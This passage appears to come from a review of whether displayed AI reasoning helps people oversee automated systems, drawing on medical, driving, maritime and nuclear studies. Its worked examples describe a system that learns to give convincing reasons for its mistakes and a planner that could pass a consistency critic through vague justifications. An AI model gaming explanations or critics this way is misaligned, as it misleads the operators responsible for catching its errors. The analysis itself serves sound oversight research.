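In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals for the same weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration had called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Jabbour and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians who saw a model's reasoning would catch a bad model.

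In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, lab results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients unaided, six with an AI model's ratings, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

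Three of the six AI-assisted cases used a reasonably accurate model, and the other three used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The heatmap marked medically relevant parts of the lungs for the accurate model, but for the age-biased model it marked areas well outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density.

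Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
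| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy about four times as much as the accurate model raised it. According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Heatmaps did little to correct this.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the bad heatmaps to be obvious, and that the heatmaps had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance. However, the heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have had no effect or made matters slightly worse, but they may also have recovered more than half of the loss. The experiment does rule out a full recovery.

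The heatmaps were accurate in that a model that relied on bones produced a map that highlighted bones. Jabbour explains the failure by saying that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap represents and the particular heatmap in front of them. A clinician who did not know that the colours marked the model's evidence could have mistaken them for decoration or a finding.

The researchers acknowledge that a web survey differs from a hospital, and that their participants were younger than average. A clinician at work could order another test or ask a colleague, but would also have less time and more interruptions, and a patient's health could depend on the answer.

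### When checking is worth the trouble

Two accounts try to explain why explanations sometimes do reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the cost of checking an answer against its benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking cheaper. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks if

$$(1-r)\,q\,v > c$$

where $1-r$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $q$ is the chance that checking would find and fix the mistake, $v$ is what a correct answer is worth to the person, and $c$ is the effort of checking. Overreliance is then often a sensible economy and not a failure to think.

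Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they let the user verify the answer itself. If the planner's explanation in Israelsen and Ahmed's convoy is that its route avoids a washed-out bridge, the supervisor can check a map. If the explanation is that the route scored highest on expected information, the supervisor learns why the planner chose it but still cannot tell whether the route is good.

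The accounts overlap, because an explanation that lets people verify an answer also makes checking easier, but they differ when an explanation makes it easy to check the model's reasons and not its answer.

Bansal and colleagues' results may still fit the cost-benefit account, even though they paid bonuses that nobody could earn by accepting every answer, because the bonuses were small. Someone who went from accepting everything to catching six of the AI's eight mistakes would have earned $1.30 more over 50 reviews, or 2.6 cents a review. At their average pay of $15.77 an hour, participants earned that much in about six seconds. Each review took around 17 seconds, so accepting a plausible answer may have been reasonable.

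Their results on book reviews fit both accounts. Explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong, the opposite of the beer and LSAT results. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were ones that people working alone rarely made. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such clear mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. The LSAT result is harder for the verifiability account to explain, because a reader can in principle check a written argument step by step. Its defenders could reply that an argument for one option doesn't help rule out the other three.

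The apartment experiments also fit this account. The visible amounts let people check the model's arithmetic, which was never wrong, but didn't help them check the price. The note about unusual apartments helped because it made the real problem easier to notice. In the third experiment, people had already made their own estimates, so comparing them with the model's took almost no extra effort.

Jabbour and colleagues' results are the hardest for both accounts to explain. A heatmap cannot confirm that a patient has pneumonia, so the verifiability account correctly predicts that it would not lead clinicians to the right diagnosis. But the heatmap could show them, with little effort, that the model was looking in the wrong place. They could then have ignored the model, used the patient's history and lab results as they had for the first two patients, and scored about 73%, but they scored about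 64%. Perhaps they did not understand the heatmaps, or the model's rating influenced them before they looked, but neither possibility concerns how much effort it takes to check an answer.

Cau and Spano (2025) report a finding that does not fit the cost-benefit account. They compared people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people low in this trait, as expected if explanations spared them some effort. But explanations increased overreliance among people high in the trait, who should find checking easiest.

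An explanation can also fail because it gives people nothing they could use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier studies to find how much better people could do, at best, with the explanation than with what they were already using.

All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions in a study of deceptive text. They barely changed accuracy in a study of positive and negative texts, which is unsurprising because they gave people little that they didn't already have.

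### Pooled results from 2025 and 2026

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles on classification tasks, measuring effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People who had an AI's predictions and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, and 0.09 better than people who had the AI's help without explanations. Accuracy on Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 there would be about half a percentage point.

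Even this estimate may be too high. The advantage was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with unclear random assignment or selective reporting, but 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature scores, examples and counterfactuals (statements of what would have to change for the AI to answer differently).

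The results in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) seem more favourable when people with AI are compared only with people alone. The paper presents a system of AI agents that finds and combines experiments on people working with generative AI. The system's October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

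The link with explanations is exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in further ways. We would also expect the same link if explanations simply made people accept more of the AI's answers. Gains over people alone were largest where the AI was stronger than the people, and in those cases accepting more of its answers improves accuracy whether or not people understand the explanation.

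*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a trial that used a harder standard, whether people were more accurate than the AI. Of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions, 24 met it. The rate was similar among people given neutrally worded explanations and lower among those given persuasive ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that experiments like these give people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback.

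With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. In this variant of the verifiability account, people check the system over many cases instead of checking each answer.

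The evidence on feedback is only correlational, since none of the 74 studies varied feedback on purpose. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and they outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But they did equally well without explanations, so the explanations did not contribute to the gain in that experiment.

Feedback is also scarcer outside the laboratory. A clinician may learn the correct diagnosis days later or not at all, and Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. Users of reliable systems also see fewer mistakes to learn from. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study saw the AI make eight mistakes in 50 reviews. If a system is wrong once in a thousand decisions, a user would need about 8,000 decisions to see as many.

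## What displayed reasoning does to trust and reliance when an operator must act

An operator must decide whether to step in or let the system continue. Displayed reasons help with that choice only if the reasons for the system's wrong decisions tend to look worse than the reasons for its right ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much help to expect.

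### What a display should do to trust

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them are wrong. The operator reads the displayed reason for each one and stops any decision that looks implausible. Right decisions look implausible 2% of the time, perhaps because of clumsy wording, and wrong decisions look implausible 80% of the time. The chance that an implausible decision really is wrong is then

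$$P(W \mid I) = \frac{P(I \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(I \mid W)\,P(W) + P(I \mid R)\,P(R)} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 0.68$$

$W$ and $R$ stand for a wrong and a right decision, $I$ for a decision that looks implausible, and the vertical bar means "given". The operator stops 59 decisions, of which 40 are wrong and 19 are right. The operator should put the chance of an error at 5% before reading the display, then raise it to 68% if the decision looks implausible or lower it to about 1% if it looks fine.

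Suppose the developers trained the system on readers' approval, and it learned to give convincing reasons for its mistakes. If its wrong decisions look implausible only 10% of the time, the operator catches 5 errors instead of 40 and still stops the same 19 correct decisions.

| Wrong decisions that look implausible | Errors caught, out of 50 | Right decisions stopped | Chance of error if implausible | Chance of error if plausible |
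|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 19 | 68% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5 | 19 | 21% | 4.6% |
| 2% | 1 | 19 | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, wrong decisions are no more likely than right ones to look implausible. The operator learns nothing from the display and would do just as well by stopping 20 decisions at random.

A supplier could easily miss this loss. Between the first row and the second, needless stops stay at 19 and total interventions fall from 59 to 24, which looks like an improvement. If an error does harm $H$ and a needless stop does harm $C$, the net benefit of intervening falls from $40H - 19C$ to $5H - 19C$. Stopping implausible decisions is worthwhile with the informative display if an error does at least half as much harm as a needless stop, but with the gamed display an error must do nearly four times as much.

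Bayes' rule also implies that the operator's trust, averaged over all 1,000 decisions, should stay at 95%, because that is how often the system is right. A display that justifies more trust in some decisions must therefore justify less in others. If people trust every decision more after reading the explanations, either they trusted the system too little before or they trust it too much now.

The calculation doesn't require the explanation to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation-highlighting system would score very well on this measure, even though its users would have no reason to expect the pattern to hold in new conditions. It also doesn't matter why the operator misses a bad reason. If clinicians overlook a heatmap that accurately shows that the model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray, it protects patients no better than a gamed one would.

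### Passengers who notice a wrong explanation

Passengers sharply lower their opinion of a car when they can tell that its explanation is wrong, even if it drives well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car in difficult situations, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or another driver turning from the wrong lane. Each person saw nine situations, each with three different explanations, which were shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud. The car drove identically every time.

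In one situation, the accurate explanation was that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing. A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, that a cyclist was crossing. In the third, both were wrong, and the car announced that it was merging right because of the cyclist. After each video, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control.

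| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues, because participants had watched the same faultless driving each time.

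Whether that drop was a mistake depends on how a car's captions relate to its driving. If one perception system serves both, a car that captions a pedestrian as a cyclist may also misjudge how the person will move, so the caption is evidence about the driving. If a separate module writes the captions, the error may be very weak evidence about it. Passengers cannot tell how closely the two are linked in their car, and the link varied widely between the driving VLAs that researchers tested. In this experiment, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the captions carried no information about the driving, but participants could not have known that.

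Some of the actions the car wrongly announced would have caused a crash if it had carried them out. These errors lowered confidence in the driving by a further 0.45 points and satisfaction by a further 0.46. They had no significant effect on comfort or on the choice to take control, and few participants were still willing to leave the car in control. In a real car, announcing the wrong action could itself be dangerous, because a passenger might grab the wheel to prevent a manoeuvre the car was never going to make.

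The study probably overstates how easily passengers notice errors. Participants saw the same scene with both right and wrong explanations, and two thirds of the explanations they heard were wrong. Their average age was under 24, and they watched videos and never had to take the wheel. After the experiment, they trusted self-driving cars in general about as much as before, but felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

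Even when the explanations were accurate and the car drove without fault, people chose to rely on it only about a third of the time. A manufacturer could reasonably want to raise that figure. It could do so by making its explanations more accurate or by making mistakes in them harder to notice.

### Vague wording that conceals errors

In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) tested explanations too vague to reveal the car's errors. Thirty-nine people wearing virtual reality headsets took three rides in a driving simulator, each roughly four minutes long, in varying order. The car announced what it detected and why it acted.

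On one ride, the car's explanations were abstract. They called every traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour, and every car, motorbike or bicycle a "vehicle". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific enough to expose any errors in perception. One of these rides had a single wrong explanation out of 22, which called another car a van. The other had 12 wrong out of 24, including one that described a green light as switched off. The car obeyed the rules of the road and avoided collisions on all three rides.

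| Average response | Abstract wording | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a button for feeling unsafe, anxious or confused | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher on the ride with many exposed errors than on either of the other two. The wish to take over was significantly higher on that ride than on the ride with abstract wording, but not significantly higher than on the ride with one error.

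The paper's summary states that abstract explanations that hid errors lowered feelings of safety, but the reported statistics do not support this. Perceived safety did not differ significantly between the abstract ride and either specific ride, and it was almost identical on the abstract ride and the specific ride with one error. The paper reports a significant drop only between the two specific rides.

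Passengers felt about as safe with abstract wording as with specific wording that was nearly always right. "Vehicle ahead" correctly describes a van even if the car mistook it for a bus, so nobody can use the phrase to judge how well the car perceives. The experiment can't show how people would feel about a car that perceives badly and gives vague explanations, because the abstract ride had no set error rate. But the researchers edited that ride's explanations to conceal any errors, so passengers would have had little to alert them.

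Concealing errors from passengers is easier to defend than concealing them from a supervisor. Omeiza and colleagues call it a paradox that more openness can make a ride worse. Their passengers could not take control, and the exposed errors did not affect the driving, so hearing about them made people anxious without making anyone safer. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was doing the right thing, which would be good behaviour in a safety driver. A remote operator who might have to take over, or a developer who could fix the fault, can use the details that the abstract wording removes.

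### Supervisors who accept or reject advice

People who supervise drones, ships and power plants can act on what they read, and researchers have tested displays on them for longer. In this field, showing a system's workings to its operator usually goes by the name of transparency. The best-known framework is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The model has three levels of display to match:

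- Level 1 shows the system's goals and the action that it proposes. The convoy planner from Israelsen and Ahmed's example would show its next turn.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning, for instance that a sensor on the other road has just raised an alarm.
- Level 3 adds the outcome that it expects and how uncertain it is, such as the vehicle's probability of escape.

Displayed reasoning in the narrow sense is level 2, which is the hardest level for an operator to verify. A supervisor can compare the announced turn with the turn the vehicle takes, and can check many predictions of escape against how many runs succeed. But no later event shows whether the sensor alarm was the planner's real reason.

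Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, used the model in an experiment where participants supervised a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software assistant recommended a best plan and a backup, and the participant gave the orders. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Performance and trust rose with transparency, and neither workload nor response time increased.

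The assistant was wrong on three missions out of every eight, always because it lacked outside information such as the commander's intent. This is close to the best case for displayed reasoning. An operator who has that information can see what is missing from the assistant's reasons, and errors this frequent give the operator good reason to check. Neither condition would hold for a mature system that fails once in a thousand decisions because of a fault in its own perception.

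Other experiments point in a similar direction, with exceptions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields, about half of them military. The results depended on what people had to do:

| Operator's task | Experiments | Performance | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
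| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | More correct acceptances and rejections in most experiments that measured them; response times mixed | No change found |
| Monitor the system and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better, with faster responses and more problems detected | Mostly lower or unchanged |
| Only monitor | 6 | Rarely measured, with no clear benefit | Mixed |

Only two of the 17 experiments found that transparency increased workload. The extra information may spare people the effort of working out what a system is doing. However, twelve experiments used participants who were not experts in the job, and some samples were as small as ten people. The reviewers could not pool the results because many papers reported too few statistics.

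### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, studied licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In their first two experiments, the displays showed what individual controllers, interlocks and automatic programs were doing, for example with a marker next to the relevant component. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews responded faster to faults, detected more deviations and found the work less demanding.

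In the third experiment, one automatic system carried out the plant's operating procedures, and separate displays showed its past and current activities. The benefits disappeared, and crews with the displays detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often than crews without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the automatic system at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention.

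This is especially discouraging for displays of reasoning, because an autonomous vehicle is much more like the plant-wide system than like a single valve controller. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so either could have caused the failure. A designer could fix a placement problem by moving the information next to whatever it describes, but a better layout may not help if the kind of automation was the cause.

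Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, also question the evidence for Chen's three-level model. Designers have interpreted the levels differently, even within the laboratory that developed them, so two "level 2" displays may have little in common. Experiments have usually compared more transparency with less, without including a group that had none, and the gains in situation awareness have been weak or absent. They accept that the evidence for task performance and trust is stronger, but call it "fickle".

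Two statistical summaries disagree about how transparency affects performance on average. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports that in one, Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. But Rajabiyazdi, who pooled ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. An average depends heavily on which experiments it includes, because the kind of display, the task and the system's reliability all vary between them. A team choosing a display for its operators would learn more from the experiments closest to their job than from either average.

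### More agreement and less checking

Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency makes people depend more on automation. As in the laboratory experiments, this helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency typically helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but in some research it biased them towards agreement and made them less accurate.

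*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that with more transparency, people checked the automation's advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. High-risk missions normally made them take longer to decide, but transparency eliminated this delay. The paper counts the reduced checking and the eliminated delay as benefits, since people reached decisions of the same quality with less effort.

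Relying on the display instead of checking independently is reasonable if the display gives operators the same information they would have found by checking, but risky if the display could be gamed. An operator who stops checking because the reasons look good loses the only evidence that doesn't depend on the system's own account. In the worked example, suppose the operator used to catch 20 of the 50 errors by checking independently and now relies on the display alone. An informative display would double the number caught to 40, but the gamed one would cut it to 5, fewer than with no display.

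A manufacturer could not rely on trust ratings to detect this. Pharmer and colleagues cite Patton and Wickens's summary of earlier experiments, in which people who trusted automation more were not significantly more likely to depend on it. Making the automation more reliable changed trust more than twice as much as it changed dependence. The passenger studies can therefore show how wrong explanations affect people's feelings about a car, but they are weak evidence about when someone would take over the driving.

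Pharmer and colleagues measured trust and reliance in a simplified ship simulator. Participants had to avoid a collision with another ship, and an automated aid recommended turning left or right. It was right on 28 of the 32 occasions that called for a turn. In an earlier study with a similar aid, people followed the advice only 71% of the time, even though it was right 87% of the time. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right, which matched the collision rules they had learned, but only 63% of those to turn left. When they ignored the aid, they passed less than half as far from the other ship as when they followed it.

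The new version of the aid took the collision rules into account, and participants learned this before they started. They followed its advice more often and steered more safely. Pharmer and colleagues credit the explanation, but the aid's method had also changed, so some of the gain may have come from advice that better matched what people already believed. In a second experiment, half the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. Trust and compliance were only weakly related in both experiments.

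Participants in the second experiment followed the aid less on hard problems, where it made more mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues found the opposite with their videos. After accounting for the risk of harm, they found that people were more willing to rely on the car when the driving looked difficult. The difference may be because the car in the videos never made a driving mistake, and people seem willing to hand over a hard task until they see the machine fail at it.

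### Time pressure, rare failures and several vehicles

Operators need time to read a system's displayed reasoning. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 34 ship navigators interpreted the decisions of an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. More transparency improved their situation awareness without adding to their workload, and helped them understand the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. The researchers advise caution in applications where time is short.

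A ship's navigator may have minutes to consider a turn, while a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 20 m in each extra second the driver spends reading. Tatasciore and Loft point out in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* that time pressure can also make people use automated advice less accurately and find the work harder. So a display that helps a navigator may be useless to a driver, even if its content is equally good.

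Operators who have more time may not use it, either. In another study of ship collision avoidance, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that extra layers of information improved some aspects of situation awareness but not others. They also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Participants preferred the layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next.

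Rare failures cause a different problem, because false alarms outnumber real errors. Suppose the system in the worked example improves until only 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, and the display works as well as before. Over 100,000 decisions, the operator would stop 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 1,998 correct ones. Fewer than 4% of the stops would be justified, compared with 68% before. To get back to 68%, only about 1 in 2,600 correct decisions could look implausible, instead of 1 in 50.

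An operator who intervenes wrongly 25 times for every error caught will probably stop intervening, and most of the time not intervening will look like good judgement. Experiments rarely reproduce this situation. The advice was wrong on 37.5% of missions in Mercado and colleagues' experiment and on one turn in eight in the ship simulator.

The consequences of inattention also grow as automation does more of the work. Slides that NASA published use Wickens and Sebok's analogy of a tree that falls harder the taller it stands. A more capable system helps more when it works, but its supervisor handles its failures worse, partly because they lose track of the situation. The slides suggest that transparency can reduce the damage by keeping the supervisor informed. The third nuclear experiment is a reason to test whether it does so on the actual system.

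Suppose an operator supervises ten vehicles that each make one decision a minute, leaving six seconds to check each decision. If checking a plan and its reasons takes eight seconds, the operator can check only three quarters of the decisions. With the informative display in the worked example, the operator would then catch 30 of the 50 errors instead of 40. If checking a plan alone takes five seconds, the operator can check every decision. Showing the reasons is then worthwhile only if the operator would catch fewer than 30 errors from the plans alone.

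### When pilots had no display to read

The two fatal crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, show what can happen when operators get no account of a system's actions. Skraaning and colleagues examined the accidents for lessons about nuclear control rooms. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle.

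On both flights, the sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose towards the ground. The pilots could not tell from the cockpit what MCAS was doing or why. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight crew's manual and the training for the new model because it assumed the system would work reliably in the background. Early in the design, Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but it later merged this with another system's failure indicator.

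Skraaning and colleagues conclude that visible automation could have greatly helped the pilots dealing with MCAS. They do not think every automatic function needs a display, and they point out that electronic stability control in cars saves thousands of lives a year without a display explaining its corrections. A driver who had to read about each correction would probably be worse off. MCAS was different because its designers relied on pilots to counteract it if it failed, and pilots could do that more easily if they knew what they were counteracting.

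A message such as "lowering nose, angle too steep" would have been a faithful explanation, because the software was acting on the false sensor reading. Pilots could also have checked it against the aircraft's attitude and their other instruments. It is much harder to know whether these crews could have done so in time, with alarms sounding and the nose already dropping.

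## Tying displayed reasoning to the action

MCAS followed a fixed rule, so a programmer could have written a caption that accurately explained its actions. A neural planner has no such rule, and its text may not match its path. Engineers who want to display its reasons therefore have to build a connection between the two. They have tried rewarding consistency between them in training, checking each action against the stated plan before the machine moves, forcing the decision through variables that people can read, and displaying boxes and paths instead of sentences.

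### Rewarding consistency in training

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. They first tested whether ordinary training improves both. They ran the versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

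The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably in scenes where its text also improved. But its paths often improved where the text stayed the same or got worse, so better driving doesn't guarantee better reasons. The comparison split 200 scenes among several groups, which left too few in each to measure how closely the two are linked.

Foutter and colleagues therefore trained their own planner to be consistent. It describes the scene, justifies what it will do, picks a manoeuvre from a fixed list (such as "yield" with "lane keeping"), and then produces a path of 24 points covering six seconds. They defined five checks:

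1. The scene description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path does what the justification claims, such as slowing down.

The second check was different in practice. The researchers instructed labellers to judge whether the camera image supports the justification and to ignore the scene description. So nothing tests whether the justification uses the description before it.

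Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled 40,000 examples, some with planted inconsistencies. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to predict Gemini's labels, and used it as a critic to score the planner's outputs during training. Pinocchio's accuracy was 87% overall and lowest on the first two checks, at 81% and 78%.

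The planner trained on about 100,000 American scenes. The table shows results on about 20,000 German ones, with Gemini as the judge.

| Reward used in training | Average path error | Passed all five checks | Description matches image | Path matches manoeuvre | Path matches justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
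| Reasoning that resembles the expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The reported 4% and 18% improvements in faithfulness are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. They measure consistency as judged by Gemini, which also labelled Pinocchio's training data, so part of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's particular judgments. Path error was also about 4% larger than with training for path accuracy alone. This kind of training adds no computing time on the road, but it can't guarantee anything about a single decision, and nearly four in ten outputs still failed at least one check.

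The planner also learned its justifications from Gemini, which was given the path the human driver took over the next six seconds and a chart of the speed. Gemini was told to explain the driving without mentioning either. As with Alpamayo's training data, the explanations were written with the outcome already known.

### Why consistency is not enough

Foutter and colleagues score a whole trace $\tau$ by multiplying the results of the checks:

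$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of five pairs, such as the manoeuvre and the path, and $R(u,v)$ is 1 if the pair is consistent and 0 if it isn't. A single failure makes the whole score 0. The paper argues that if a planner decides strictly through its written steps, and the checks make no mistakes, the score will always be 1. A failed check is therefore evidence that the planner does not decide that way. A score of 1 doesn't prove that it does, because a planner could work out its path directly from the images and write a matching account.

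The argument assumes that if one step depends on another, the two agree in meaning. ORION is a reason to doubt this, because text about a pedestrian affected its path but made it plan to go faster. The definition of deciding "strictly through the written steps" is also too strict for a real car. It lets the images affect the path only through the chosen manoeuvre, but "yield" with "lane keeping" does not specify the bend in the lane or the distance to the pedestrian. Any usable planner has to draw on the images again to place its path, so the images can always affect the path without going through the text.

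The test on rare scenes does not show whether this planner uses that workaround. The researchers used Gemini to add hazards such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist to 66 of the German scenes. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave a fitting reason and a matching path in 5 of 66 scenes (7.6%), compared with 3 of 65 (4.6%) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is small enough to be due to chance.

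Judged by its path alone, the planner responded suitably in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for a version trained from the same starting point on path accuracy only and 10 for Alpamayo-1.5. But in 16 of the 21, the reason it gave did not match the suitable path, so displaying that reason would not have explained the correct reaction. Even a perfect match would not show that the text had steered the car, because the researchers changed only the image.

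### Training against a critic

A model trained against a critic learns whatever raises the critic's score, and one way to avoid contradicting yourself is to say less. Gemini's instructions count a justification as consistent with the path if it is too vague to make a specific claim about movement. If a share $v$ of justifications is vague, and a share $m$ of the specific ones match the path, the fifth check passes at a rate of

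$$v + (1-v)\,m$$

Suppose every justification from the planner trained on path accuracy was specific, so that $m$ is 59.1%. Making 29% of them vague would raise the rate to 71.1%, the figure for the planner trained with Pinocchio, without any change in the driving. There is no evidence that this happened, but the pass rate alone can't rule it out. The vague justifications would omit the details that let an operator notice a wrong caption, as did the abstract wording that Omeiza and colleagues tested.

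Foutter and colleagues hold the critic fixed while the planner trains, so training can keep exploiting the same mistake in the critic. They warn that a miscalibrated critic can push the planner towards a false notion of consistency. Their comparison with human annotators doesn't rule this out, because it used examples from before the planner had trained against the critic. Even if the critic agrees with people on ordinary text, it may not agree with them on text optimized to score well with it.

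Pinocchio's penalty applies to a mismatch between what the planner says and how it drives, whereas Google's accidental penalty applied to admissions of shortcuts. Pinocchio's planner can therefore also avoid the penalty by driving as it said it would. To find out whether it is doing this or changing its justifications instead, a developer could count the specific claims in each justification before and after training, and have people judge a fresh sample from the trained planner.

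### Checking the action before the machine moves

A run-time check applies to individual decisions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built one for a robot arm in *Do What You Say*. In their example, a robot tasked with putting the soup and the butter in a basket correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but then reaches for the cream cheese.

One method samples several action sequences for the same written step and simulates the result of each. A separate vision-language model compares the results with the step, and the robot carries out the sequence that matches best. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and beat earlier methods by up to 15% on tasks that combined learned skills in new ways. The robot's model needed no retraining.

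This binds text to action more tightly than a training reward does, because the text now helps select the action. If the written step changed from soup to butter, the check would favour a different movement. But it can only choose from what the model offers. If each sampled sequence has a probability $p$ of achieving the written step, and the $K$ samples are independent, the chance that at least one does is

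$$1-(1-p)^K$$

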